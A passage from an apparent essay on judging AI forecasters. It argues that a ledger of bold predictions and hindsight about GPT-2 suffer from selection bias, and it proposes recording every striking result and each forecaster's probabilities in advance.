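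Both this and Todd's finding that almost everyone was too cautious can be right, although they seem to conflict. Bold claims by famous people get more attention than the median answer in a survey. All five settled predictions in the ledger were that AI would achieve something. A ledger of things experts thought AI couldn't do for decades might have included the survey's estimate of 2054. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, although it may have been closer than an estimate that was 28 years too late.

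Similarly, people remember the dispute over GPT-2 because its design later succeeded. Suppose that 20 designs had each produced a striking narrow result around 2020, and only one led to general models. A critic who dismissed all 20 would have been right about 19 of them, but anyone who looked only at the successful design would conclude that an enthusiast who backed all 20 had better judgement.

A fair test would require recording every striking result as it appeared, along with each forecaster's probability that the method behind it would lead to general intelligence. Todd made his formal forecasts for a panel that recorded predictions in advance, but the ones he reports are about benchmark scores, revenue and the use of AI at work. They show that people underestimated progress on those measures, but not how well anyone can identify which narrow results will lead to something general.
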